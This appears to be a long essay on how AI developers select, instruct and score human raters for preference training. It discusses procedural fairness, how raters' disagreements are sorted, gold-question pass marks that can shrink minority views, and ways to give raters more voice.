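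Which rules of fairness matter most depends on the rater's role. Raters who extend the designers' judgment can reasonably demand a clear standard, consistent scoring and a way to correct mistakes. They have no grounds to complain about representativeness, and Coyne considers worries about diversity "simply misplaced" here. When raters provide evidence about harm, diversity matters because people in different situations can foresee different harms. When raters act as the authority, they must be representative, because they have no other claim to decide. Raters in any role are owed respectful treatment and honest explanations, because they are also workers.

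### When the procedure makes the result right

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice. In the perfect kind, there is an independent standard for a fair result and a procedure sure to meet it. His example is dividing a cake. If equal shares are fair, the person who cuts should take the last piece, because that person will then cut equally. A criminal trial is imperfect because no set of rules always convicts the guilty and acquits the innocent, which is the right result. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. If people freely enter a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is.

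According to *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, just outcomes justify the procedure in a trial, while in a lottery the procedure makes the outcome just.

Extension and evidence both fit the imperfect kind. What the designers would have said, what is true, and what the public thinks are standards independent of the ratings, and any rating process will sometimes fail to match them. Designers could make extension nearly perfect by reviewing every rating, but then they would hardly need raters. Authority fits the pure kind, but only for items such as the joke, where no independent standard settles the question and a fair vote can itself make an answer the right one to train on.

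Rawls attaches two conditions to pure procedural justice that matter for AI training. The first is that someone must actually carry out the procedure. Almost any distribution of money could have resulted from fair bets, so the fact that it could have does not justify it. Likewise, a company cannot defend the cutting joke by saying that a representative panel would have chosen it. The second is that the background conditions must be fair. For a panel, these would include how the company recruited the members, chose the items and treated dissenters.

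Procedures still matter where an independent standard exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* notes that a procedure can treat people unjustly even when it reaches the right result, for instance by giving them no adequate chance to put their case. If a company rejects a rater's correct answer and nobody will listen to the rater's case, the rater loses something, even if other raters' answers keep the model accurate.

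### Roles that conflict

Designers may want to combine roles, but Coyne calls one combination, authority and extension, flatly inconsistent. Raters have authority only if they judge independently of the designers, and a company destroys that independence when it selects them for agreement, trains them on worked examples and overrules them when they disagree.

Extension and evidence also usually conflict, because raters cannot aim at both the designers' opinion and the truth when the two differ. The exception is a designer who just wants to follow the facts or the community's view, and who should therefore choose raters who are good at tracking them. Authority and evidence combine more easily. Coyne borrows the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are randomly selected citizens.

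Two papers from 2022 show how developers have handled these roles. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The researchers hired 40 contractors using a screening test. They acknowledged that the procedure aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly those contractors and the researchers, and not to "human values" in general. Coyne reads this as extension. The researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room and favoured applicants who agreed with them, with a soft cut-off at 75 percent agreement.

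Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote the other paper, *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They banned a few raters whose work was very poor but did not filter the rest by agreement, hoping to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". Coyne classifies this as treating dissent as evidence.

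Coyne uses both papers to illustrate ways a pipeline can go wrong. The first is self-defeat, in which one part works against another. Bai's team wanted independent judgments but let raters discuss hard cases with them, which probably moved the raters' judgments towards the designers'. Coyne also criticises OpenAI for asking applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, a question that suggests raters had the evidence role. This looks like a mild inconsistency at most, since designers who want to protect a group need raters who can recognise insults to it.

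Fragmentation occurs when instructions leave raters unsure whose standard to apply. OpenAI told its raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One rater might interpret that according to company policy, another according to personal opinion, and a third according to community standards. The reward model is then trained on a mix of judgments made by different standards. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters so often disagree, though nobody seems to have tested it.

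Misattribution occurs when a developer's public account of its pipeline does not match the pipeline. A company might announce that a representative sample of the public had decided how its model handles religion, while keeping the power to overrule any of their decisions. If the model then caused harm, the raters would appear partly to blame. This is the most serious of the failures because it misleads the public as well as the raters. OpenAI's plain statement about whose preferences it had used is a good example of how to avoid it.

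### Can hired raters speak for the public?

Dissenting raters have their strongest claim in the authority role, but few existing projects seem to meet Coyne's two conditions for it, which are that the group is representative and that the company has agreed to be bound by its decisions.

Most recruitment falls short of the first condition. Fleisig and colleagues cite survey evidence from 2016 that US workers on the paid-task site Mechanical Turk were disproportionately white and young. They add that projects often don't limit how many items one person rates, so a dataset can end up recording the opinions of its busiest raters. Even a representative pool would not be enough if only three or four of its members saw each item, because a group that small cannot represent a population.

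A company could solve these problems with money, but it would have a harder time showing that people who resemble the public may act on the public's behalf, since nobody outside the company chose them or can dismiss them. Coyne relies on philosophers who would pick political representatives by lot, and admits that the idea is easier to accept for a group than for one randomly chosen person. The argument has some force, but it applies best to a panel that knows it is acting for others. A rater who thinks the job is to give a personal opinion for a few cents has not taken on that responsibility.

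Coyne accepts that companies seldom agree explicitly to be bound by raters' verdicts, but thinks designers can show consent through how they set up the role and word the instructions. This sets the bar too low, because a company can ask raters to answer "as a representative of the community" and still discard any answers it dislikes. A better test is whether the company would have to train on a verdict it disagreed with.

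One might also object that raters answer to the designers and so cannot have authority over them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then keep them at arm's length. This shows the arrangement is possible, but such agencies often have legal mandates and fixed terms, while a company can usually stop sending a rater work at any time.

Coyne's example of the authority role is jury learning, a method Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022. A model predicts how each person in a dataset would judge an item, and the developer chooses what mix of people should decide. This is an improvement because it makes the choice of whose views to follow explicit. But the developer still picks the jury, and the votes are predictions, so by Rawls's test nobody has carried out the procedure.

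For most current rating work, then, a dissenter's best complaint is that the company misread the evidence, and not that it defied a vote.

### The case for extension

Extension has advantages, although it can look like the least attractive role because it lets designers overrule everyone. Responsibility for the model stays with the developer, whereas the other roles give a company some grounds to say that it deferred to experts or to the public. Coyne worries about a "responsibility gap", in which nobody answers for the harm a model does.

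Developers also have a stake in how their models talk to people, because their reputation depends on it and they may have something like a free speech interest in it. Nobody else has much standing to insist that a chatbot sound cheerful instead of neutral. Extension may also make it easier to treat raters fairly as workers, because the company can tell them the standard in advance and refer to it when explaining a rejection.

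The main objection is that a few designers decide contested questions for a great many users. Owning a model is a good reason to control its tone, but a much weaker one to control how it handles a divisive political question.

Coyne therefore recommends a separate rating pipeline for each quality being rated. Raters who extend the designers' judgment would assess tone, perhaps with evidence about what customers like. People who know about medicine would check the accuracy of a medication dose. A sample of the community would judge whether it is offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs. A representative panel with real authority would decide whether the model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The panel could decide only whether the model should discuss the subject, since it could not change the facts about who won.

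Separate pipelines cost more, and someone must still decide how much each quality counts when, for example, the most accurate answer is also the most offensive. Coyne responds that a single overall rating also weighs these qualities against each other, but less visibly, and that designers can ask which role should set the weights. This is a fair reply to defenders of a single pipeline, but it doesn't solve the original problem, because in practice the company will assign the roles and so must use its own judgment before it defers to anyone else's.

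### Sorting disagreements

Even when raters have a clear role, designers need to know why they disagree about a particular item, because different causes call for different responses. Apart from the rater's identity, the sources of rating problems that Harvey and colleagues list fall roughly into four categories: error, an ambiguous item, an unclear instruction, and a conflict of values.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a rater who gave a useless answer, in which the model merely repeated the user's words, 1 out of 100 on one occasion and 47 on another. This was probably an error caused by careless reading. Their example of an unclear instruction is asking which answer is more "helpful", because one rater looks for information, another for emotional support, and another for something to act on.

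*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes examples of the other two categories. In one, a user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person, while the other imitated its command prompt. The request is ambiguous, and both answers fit it. Another user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer listed some, and the other said there were none. Raters who disagree about that may understand the question perfectly well but hold different values.

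A company can start to sort a disagreement by showing raters the item again. *VariErr NLI* (2024) did something similar with raters who judged whether one sentence follows from another. They explained their answers and later reviewed the explanations. An answer counted as an error only if the people who gave it no longer stood by any of their explanations. The usual practice is to have raters discuss an item until they agree, and to count those who changed their answers as having been wrong. Reviewing explanations is fairer to dissenters, who may give way in a discussion because they are tired or outnumbered.

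If the raters stand by their answers, the company can ask how each of them understood the item and the instruction. If they read the item differently, the company should add context or drop the item, and if they read the instruction differently, it should rewrite the instruction. If they understood both the same way, their disagreement probably reflects values or tastes.

The raters for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, classified their own disagreements. At first they gave identical answers for 34 to 82 percent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and identified answers that were different but equally correct, agreement was at least 72 percent for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective.

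Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets of the kind developers use to train reward models. Raters clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38 and 44 percent of the disagreements that the researchers analysed. Mistakes in the answers, which raters can overlook or weigh differently, contributed to 14 and 24 percent. Rater error therefore doesn't explain most of the disagreement, but much of it was not a deep conflict of values either. If Coyne is right about style, developers may settle much of this disagreement as they like. Overruling a rater needs a better justification in disputes about refusals and safety, which were common in one of the datasets.

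### How sorting goes wrong

The most damaging mistake is to treat every disagreement as error. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who did this, rejecting the work of many raters and refusing to pay them. That is unfair, and it doesn't improve the data if the instructions were at fault.

Fleisig and colleagues trace part of the problem to two meanings of "bias". A rater whose scores are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. If the rater belongs to the community under discussion and understands a remark that the others missed, the average may reflect the other raters' prejudice. In one study they cite, practitioners could not tell minority opinions from careless work.

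Designers can also go wrong by forcing agreement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, cite a project that classified violence on television. The researchers achieved high agreement, but their scheme grouped *America's Funniest Home Videos* with *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about a lawman, and few viewers would accept that grouping. Kraus and Kroll suggest that designers decide in advance whether a task has one right answer, like counting words, or depends on people's beliefs, like identifying sexist language.

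Some ratings fit none of the four categories because the rater has no real view. Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone had scored the same answer at least 15 points apart, and judged that 25 reflected no real preference. They had picked these cases for inconsistency, so the proportion among all ratings is certainly lower. Still, a company that preserved every disagreement as a valuable perspective would preserve some that reflected no real view.

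Removing inconsistent raters can change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this in a dataset on harmful requests, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 percent of them. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. They may have been more careful, but a rater who gives almost everything a high score will also look consistent. Consistency also doesn't rule out a misunderstanding, since a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a repeat test.

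The categories also overlap. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that people from different groups can read the same ambiguous wording in systematically different ways, so one disagreement can stem from both language and identity. Three members of Zhang's team independently identified the causes of 50 disagreements from each dataset, and their chance-corrected agreement was only moderate (0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect). A company should therefore hesitate to penalise a rater just because one manager has classified a dissent as an error.

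### When an AI applies written principles

An AI rater has no standing of its own because it isn't a member of the public and so can't represent people as one of them. Its rating of a joke is at best a prediction of how people would rate it. Harvey and colleagues count AI ratings as faulty in any task meant to collect human preferences, regardless of what the ratings are.

In Constitutional AI, standing belongs mainly to whoever writes the principles. When designers write them, Coyne sees the choice of principles as extension and their application as closer to evidence, because the model draws on a vast body of human writing to interpret words such as "harmful". Coyne considers this mixture often incoherent in ordinary RLHF, but it seems defensible here if the designers simply want the model to give the words their usual meaning. If a representative public body writes the principles, the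 AI extends that body's judgment instead of the designers'.

Written principles do not remove the need for judgment. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. One principle favours accuracy, another referral to experts and a third reducing anxiety, and each supports a different answer. Judges face similar conflicts between legal principles, but other courts can review their decisions, and precedent develops slowly. A model's way of resolving a conflict, by contrast, can affect millions of conversations at once. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of its method, in which the model used one principle from a list each time it compared two answers. That method includes no rule for which principle should take priority when they conflict.

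Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles, asked GPT-4o which of two answers each principle favoured, and compared the results with human ratings in two safety datasets. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. In the rest, they either favoured the same answer or favoured neither. When they favoured the same answer, human raters chose the other one 29 percent of the time in one dataset and 14 percent in the second. GPT-4o did so less than 1 percent of the time.

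The human raters had not worked from these principles, so this does not show that they were careless. GPT-4o also had an advantage, because it had decided what the principles required. Some of the human ratings that Buyl and colleagues call arbitrary may have been reasonable objections to the principles themselves. An AI rater that follows its list of principles faithfully will not raise such objections, so a company that relies on one needs another way to find out that a principle is wrong.

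## Selecting, instructing and scoring raters without removing dissent

Human raters can object to a bad principle only while they remain on the project. Companies have good reason to screen them, because some people click through the work without reading it and others misunderstand what the company wants. But most screens measure how often a rater agrees with someone else, and a careful rater with an unusual view may disagree as often as a careless one.

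### Entry tests, gold questions and agreement thresholds

In an entry test, applicants do sample work and the company compares it with its own answers. OpenAI's screen for InstructGPT in 2022 is an early example from chatbot training. Ouyang and colleagues set a soft cut-off of 75 percent agreement on two tasks, flagging sensitive text and comparing outputs. They also had applicants write replies to sensitive requests, with a soft cut-off of 6 out of 7. They made the final choice by judgment, because applicants had also reported which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, and nobody could score that objectively. Using judgment let the researchers keep a thoughtful applicant who fell short of 75 percent, but it also meant two applicants with the same scores could get different results.

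*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (Alim, Tamim et al., 2026) describes how 14 native Bangla speakers classified about 200,000 social media comments on the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh as positive, neutral or negative. After the raters had trained and qualified, two of them rated each comment independently, and a senior validator decided whenever they disagreed. In a blind audit of a sample, the auditors' labels matched the final ones 94.2 percent of the time.

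Because each comment ends up with a single label, this process can discard a rater's dissent even when it keeps the rater. A single label is defensible for much of this material. For example, one person responded to a report that a prime minister's servant had amassed a fortune by calling it a matter of pride, and an experienced reader can usually tell that this is sarcasm. But experience doesn't give a senior validator the same advantage in deciding whether a joke about a religious community is acceptable.

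Gold questions keep testing raters after they start work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses them as part of a contract between a company that cannot see how hard a rater is trying and a rater who would like to save effort. The company estimates the rater's effort from their answers to the gold questions and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a test.

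If raters' effort were fixed, the role of luck in the test result would shrink exponentially as the company added questions. But raters who know there is a pass mark can reduce their effort until they are just above it, where luck matters most. Liu and colleagues prove that even a well-designed contract then reduces the variance of the pass-or-fail result only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. By that formula, going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the variance by a little under 60 percent. A rater who puts in exactly the effort the company wants can therefore still fail by bad luck, even on a fairly long test.

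Liu and colleagues conclude from their analysis that gold questions should look like the rest of the work, so that raters treat them the same way, and should have answers that are close to certain. If people split evenly over a question, a company cannot tell from one answer whether a rater thought about it or clicked at random.

In an experiment with 90 raters from Prolific, Liu and colleagues compared realistic gold questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Raters who got every gold question right were more accurate on the remaining items than those who missed at least one, and this gap was wider with the realistic questions. This is evidence that realistic questions detect inattention better. However, accuracy on preference items presumably meant matching the preferences already in the dataset, so the experiment cannot show whether some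 of the "inaccurate" raters were paying attention but disagreed.

A company can also compare raters with one another. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, lists agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as the two standard screens, and notes that developers use expert agreement to keep only raters who closely match the experts. Some early evidence suggests that screening by agreement achieves little. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters who compared summaries agreed with each other 72 percent of the time, and leaving out those with poorer agreement rates did not help. Taking the most common answer of three raters, however, raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent.

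Some projects drop disputed items instead of people. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI assistants know when to apply a user's remembered preferences, had three raters judge each item and kept only the unanimous ones. This excluded cases such as a distinctive formatting style that one reader might find helpful and another might find out of place in formal writing. The researchers wanted a model's errors to be easy to interpret, which is a reasonable aim for a test. But a model could score perfectly without showing how it handles matters on which people disagree. A company that trained only on unanimous items would discard the cutting joke, along with the evidence that 40 percent of raters disliked it.

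### How a pass mark can shrink a minority

Suppose the company in the joke example mixes 40 gold questions into the work and sets a pass mark of 75 percent, or 30 correct answers. Thirty of the questions are ordinary, such as whether an answer gives the right date for a treaty. The other ten are contested jokes, for which the designers chose answers that suit the majority's sense of humour. Every rater has a 90 percent chance of matching the gold answer on an ordinary question. On a contested one, the chance is 80 percent for raters in the group of 60 and only 20 percent for raters in the group of 40. If each answer is independent, the results are as follows.

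| | Group of 60 | Group of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on 30 ordinary questions | 27 | 27 |
| Average score on 10 contested questions | 8 | 2 |
| Average total out of 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Chance of reaching 30 | 99 percent | 41 percent |
| Raters expected to remain | 59.5 | 16.5 |

The smaller group's share of the raters falls from 40 percent to about 22 percent, although its members are as careful as the other raters. How much this changes the ranking of the jokes depends on how the company combines the ratings.

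The average member of the smaller group misses the pass mark by one question, so the group's share of the places depends heavily on where the company sets the mark. The group would keep about 34 percent of the places with a pass mark of 70 percent, but only about 7 percent with a pass mark of 80 percent. A manager who raised the pass mark slightly to catch more careless work would probably not realize that this would almost eliminate one side of a disagreement.

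Scoring raters on only the 30 ordinary questions removes the gap. The 75 percent mark then requires 23 correct answers, about 99 percent of both groups pass, and the smaller group keeps its 40 percent share. The test also still screens out careless raters. If each question has two possible answers, someone who chooses at random has about a 1 in 400 chance of passing, compared with 1 in 900 on the full test. In real projects the groups may also differ on ordinary questions, for instance because some raters work in a second language, so this change might not close the gap completely.

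Someone still has to decide which questions are ordinary. Liu and colleagues select gold questions automatically, using the pairs of answers about which a reward model is most certain. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the human preference for more than 90 percent of the tenth of pairs with the highest certainty. But a reward model that learned from majority verdicts may be very certain about an item that split its raters 60 to 40, so this method could select contested questions. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts check the selection. It would be safer still to try the questions on a varied group of raters first and remove any that divide them.

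Filters that look for unusual answers have the same problem on real data. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such filters on two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers, meaning people who gave careless or dishonest answers for money. In the first, 123 people had rated 350 items for safety, and 15 percent of the raters were spammers. The second was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 19 percent of whom were spammers.

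On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. On the safety ratings, two filters did slightly better than keeping everyone, but only while they removed fewer than 10 percent of raters. Once a filter had removed more than about 5 percent, the average rating generally moved further from the genuine raters' average.

The filters failed largely because they treat unusual or erratic answers as a sign of spam. Most of the real spammers were statistically indistinguishable from genuine raters, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over. If "No" is the most common answer, someone who always clicks "No" will agree fairly well with other people. An agreement threshold can therefore keep that person and dismiss someone who reads every item and holds a minority view.

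Fleisig and colleagues recommend also looking at other signals, such as how long a rater spends on each item, and using unambiguous test questions. The second suggestion matches the remedy in the example. Their evidence covers only two datasets, and they acknowledge that the original projects may have misidentified some spammers.

Statistical models can do better if they allow different groups to have different correct answers. In simulations for *NUTMEG* (2025), a model of this kind recovered most of the minority's answers, even though the minority supplied only a quarter as much data as the majority. Conventional models became less accurate about the minority as the number of divisive items grew, and could lead a manager to mistake good raters for bad ones. The new model was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, and simulated raters are more orderly than real ones.

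Failing most of the 40 would not necessarily be wrong. If the company hired raters only to extend its designers' judgment, including their sense of humour, the test worked. But the company could not present the ratings from those who passed as evidence of what the public finds funny. It should also tell applicants plainly that it is testing their taste, because those who fail will otherwise assume that it found their work careless.

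### Asking for a view, a fact or a ruling

Raters can only match a standard that someone has explained to them. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instructions. Descriptive instructions ask raters for their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed survey. Prescriptive instructions ask them to apply a single view that the designers have written down. Descriptive instructions suit raters who provide evidence about public opinion, while prescriptive instructions suit raters who extend the designers' judgment to new cases.

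To compare them, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had each group judge the same 200 Twitter posts. Raters in the first group were asked whether they personally felt each post was hateful. On average, pairs of raters in this group agreed 74 percent of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.20. The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Pairs in this group agreed 94 percent of the time on average, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.78.

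The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech. Its members agreed with one another no more than the people who gave personal opinions (73 percent, or 0.15 after correction). Without detailed guidance, they seem to have relied on their own views. A company that gives raters a one-line definition and then removes those who disagree is therefore penalising them for a gap in its own instructions.

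Röttger and colleagues argue that designers should act when raters disagree under prescriptive instructions, because either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. Under descriptive instructions, they say, agreement measures how subjective the task is, not how well the raters performed. The group given guidelines agreed more, but its answers were not necessarily better, because the guidelines may have been flawed.

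Each kind of instruction has drawbacks. Descriptive ratings may need dozens or even hundreds of raters per item to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that recruited 641 people but could afford to show them only 15 examples. Prescriptive guidelines are slow to write and never cover everything, and whoever writes them decides whose view counts. But dissenters can read a written standard and challenge it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters also record which guideline they applied to each item, since projects normally lose this information. A manager could then see whether two raters who disagreed had read the same rule differently or applied different rules.

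Detailed guidelines do not settle whether raters should report facts or make rulings. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) ran the outfit experiment mentioned earlier and three others for *Judging facts, judging norms*. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, rules for dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for online comments. Each policy prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each policy, they had Mechanical Turk workers judge 2,000 images or short texts.

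Twenty people who had not seen the rule said whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted a violation if a person reported any of them. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked out the features that justified their answer. The first method produced more violations under all four policies, although the two should logically give the same results. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for outfits and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs.

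The gap was often larger for items that people found hard to judge. Among contentious meals, as many as 63 percent received significantly different judgments under the two methods. Balagopalan and colleagues found that telling the first group about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference. Whether people gave their ruling before or after identifying the features did not matter either. The researchers, too, suspect that people were thinking about the harm a mistaken ruling could do.

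Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of judgments and tested how well they predicted people's rulings. Models trained on the factual answers were less accurate and more likely to report violations where people saw none. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels, or discarding at least half the data. The models were image and text classifiers. If the effect carries over to chatbots, one trained to refuse whenever raters report insulting language will probably refuse more often than those raters would want.

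Balagopalan and colleagues classify both of Röttger's approaches as factual, because both ask whether a post is hateful, not whether it breaks a platform's policy. A company could therefore follow Röttger's advice and still ask the wrong question. The experiments do not show that the more lenient rulings were correct, and the researchers leave open whether it is better to establish facts before making a ruling. But they argue that if rulings do not follow mechanically from facts, people from different groups and cultures will probably rule differently. In that case the choice of raters matters more, and replacing rulings with factual questions will not make that choice neutral.

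### Whether the same rules for everyone are fair

Giving every rater the same instructions, gold questions and pass mark protects raters from favouritism and tells them what the company expects. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Consensus Trap* that this uniformity also does harm. Using two Sanskrit terms for justice, they say companies pursue *niti* (standardised rules and consistent institutions) at the expense of *nyaya* (the removal of actual injustice). By treating raters as interchangeable, companies discard what people know from their own lives, such as a disabled person's ability to recognise a subtle insult.

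Munir and colleagues base this on a review of work published between 2020 and 2025 at seven conferences. They narrowed 30,897 records to 3,043 with a keyword search. Three reviewers then screened titles and abstracts, keeping a paper if at least two agreed, which left 489. After reading these in full, the team kept 346 and grouped them by theme.

Several of the themes concern screening. Designers have an incentive to remove divergent raters or ratings because doing so raises agreement scores. Raters guess what the company wants and suppress their own views when they fear losing pay, so a dataset can show a consensus that its raters never held. Designers also remove small groups when they clean data. In one study that Munir and colleagues cite, 42 percent of experiments had excluded minorities this way.

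The review is good evidence that these problems occur in many settings, but it cannot show how common they are, because a thematic review does not count pipelines. More than half of the papers it covers come from two conferences on how people interact with computers and with each other. Only 18 come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference to which the team applied a stricter filter. Munir and colleagues also acknowledge leaving out journals, workshops and most work by practitioners.

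Their criticism is about consistency, which is only one of Leventhal's six rules, so it doesn't cover all of procedural justice as psychologists understand it. The test in the joke example is consistent but still a poor procedure by the field's own standards. The criticism applies most strongly to companies that treat consistency as all that fairness requires.

Setting a lower pass mark for the group of 40 would abandon consistency, and it would require the company to ask raters about their background and assume that people from the same background think alike. In the example, the company can keep the same pass mark for everyone if it stops scoring the ten contested questions. Munir and colleagues want raters to help write the guidelines, and want platforms to let people refuse a task that conflicts with their community's values without lowering their rating. A company could offer both to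 every rater under the same rules. Their proposal to give community experts a final veto over automated judgments is harder to reconcile with equal treatment, because someone must choose the experts and decide which community an item concerns.

### What outsiders can check

Tyler's idea of neutrality requires decision makers to state their rules and keep to them. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined how far researchers state their rules. They used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology, published between 2018 and 2025 at the field's main venues. To check the extraction, they compared the model's answers with those people had agreed on for 72 tasks from 41 other papers. The answers matched about 80 percent of the time, roughly as often as those of two people working separately.

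| Detail | Tasks for which the paper reports it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited raters | 90.4 percent |
| Raters' expertise | 86.5 percent |
| Number of items rated | 86.0 percent |
| Availability of the guidelines | 34.1 percent |
| Raters' language proficiency | 24.0 percent |
| Raters' training | 18.7 percent |

Readers can therefore usually learn where the raters came from, but seldom how the researchers instructed or prepared them. Papers also often omit pay, measured agreement and how the researchers resolved disputes. Studies that used raters to evaluate models reported less than studies that used them to build datasets. In 2022 the field's main association introduced a checklist for researchers that covers such details, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump in reporting afterwards. Reporting had already been improving, and the improvement then slowed.

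Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that a practice missing from a paper may still have taken place. Researchers may have trained their raters carefully without mentioning it. The percentages may also be too favourable, because the keyword search was more likely to find papers that emphasise human rating. The percentages describe published research, so they are at best an indirect guide to what companies do in private.

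Even if a project reported all these details, outsiders could not tell whether a screen had removed dissent. They would need the pass mark, the gold questions and the ratings of the people who failed, and projects rarely keep those ratings. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their study of spam filters and found only two that had several ratings for each item and still included the ratings of known spammers.

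## Letting raters give reasons and discuss before a rating is final

Raters who pass a company's tests can often object to an item only by choosing an answer that other people reject. The company then knows that they disagree, but not why. The main ways designers can give raters more voice, from cheapest to most expensive, are as follows.

| Form of voice | What a rater can tell the company | Extra cost |
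|---|---|---|
| A finer scale | How strong or how certain a preference is | A few seconds per item |
| A "cannot decide" or "item is flawed" option | That a forced answer would mislead | Almost no time, but fewer usable ratings |
| A written reason | Why the rater chose an answer | More of the rater's time, and someone must read it |
| A channel to challenge the instructions | That the standard is unclear or wrong | Staff time to answer questions and revise the text |
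| Discussion with raters who disagree | A reply to the other side's argument | Several minutes per item, including waiting |

### Scales, skips and written reasons

When raters must choose between two jokes, one who slightly prefers the gentle joke gives the same answer as one who thinks the cutting joke is indefensible. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) used a more informative scale, on which raters mark the lowest and highest scores they would accept. If most raters mark a wide range, such as 2 to 9 out of 10 for the cutting joke's offensiveness, the item is probably ambiguous, and they may need to know who is telling the joke. If they mark narrow ranges that do not overlap, such as 1 to 2 and 8 to 9, they are sure of their answers and disagree, and they probably don't need that context.

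Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, replaced the usual yes-or-no question about hate speech with a list of statements, such as whether a post encourages violence or judges people by stereotypes. They tested it on 170 raters. With such a list, researchers can see when two raters both find a post insulting and differ only over whether it is dangerous. But the survey took up to ten minutes and covered only two posts, so the method is practical only for a small sample of disputed items.

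Some raters have no view to record. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research in which survey answers changed dramatically once people could say "I don't know", which suggests that many people otherwise make something up. Fleisig and colleagues recommend giving raters an "unsure/unclear" option and space for comments. Separate buttons for "I can't decide" and "this item is defective" would be better, because a company can ask someone else when a rater can't decide, but has to fix or drop a defective item. Neither button will help much if the company pays only for completed choices or counts skipped items against the rater.

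A written reason takes longer, and its value depends on who reads it. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when other raters read it. Mechanical Turk workers followed a set of rules to decide whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a particular place. In one version of the experiment, 12 workers saw a written reason for the opposite answer and could then change their own answer. This took about 14 seconds each time and raised their average accuracy by 6.8 percentage points.

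Designers can also have raters choose reasons from a list, which makes the reasons easier to count. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) gave raters six possible causes of a disagreement, including missing context, a vague definition and personal taste. Groups that blamed vague definitions, contradictory evidence or taste were less likely to have resolved their disagreement through discussion. However, raters in this analysis chose the cause after the discussion, so some may have blamed the item because they had failed to agree.

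### Challenging the instructions

A rater can apply a rule faithfully and still think it is wrong. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people a rule for choosing the better of two paths and later asked how often they had agreed with it. The average answer was 6.3 out of 7 for one rule and 4.2 for another. Any company could ask its raters a similar question at the end of a batch of work.

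A bad instruction wastes less work if it is found before the main rating starts. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) reports a pilot in which raters tried about 50 items, and the researchers answered their questions and revised the guidelines. Five raters then judged each item independently. All five gave different answers for only about 1 percent of items, which the researchers take as evidence that the remaining disagreement did not come from unclear guidelines. That conclusion seems too strong, since an unclear rule could easily split five raters three to two.

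A pilot will not catch every problem with the definitions raters use. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) describes a project involving Jigsaw, a unit of Google, in which two groups of four raters looked for qualities such as curiosity and moral outrage in 11,973 online comments. The researchers changed the definitions in response to raters' feedback during training and then froze them, but raters kept finding new difficulties for weeks. A company should therefore keep taking raters' feedback after the pilot. If it changes a rule midway, it also needs to record which version each rater used and collect new ratings for the affected items, or it will be holding raters to different standards.

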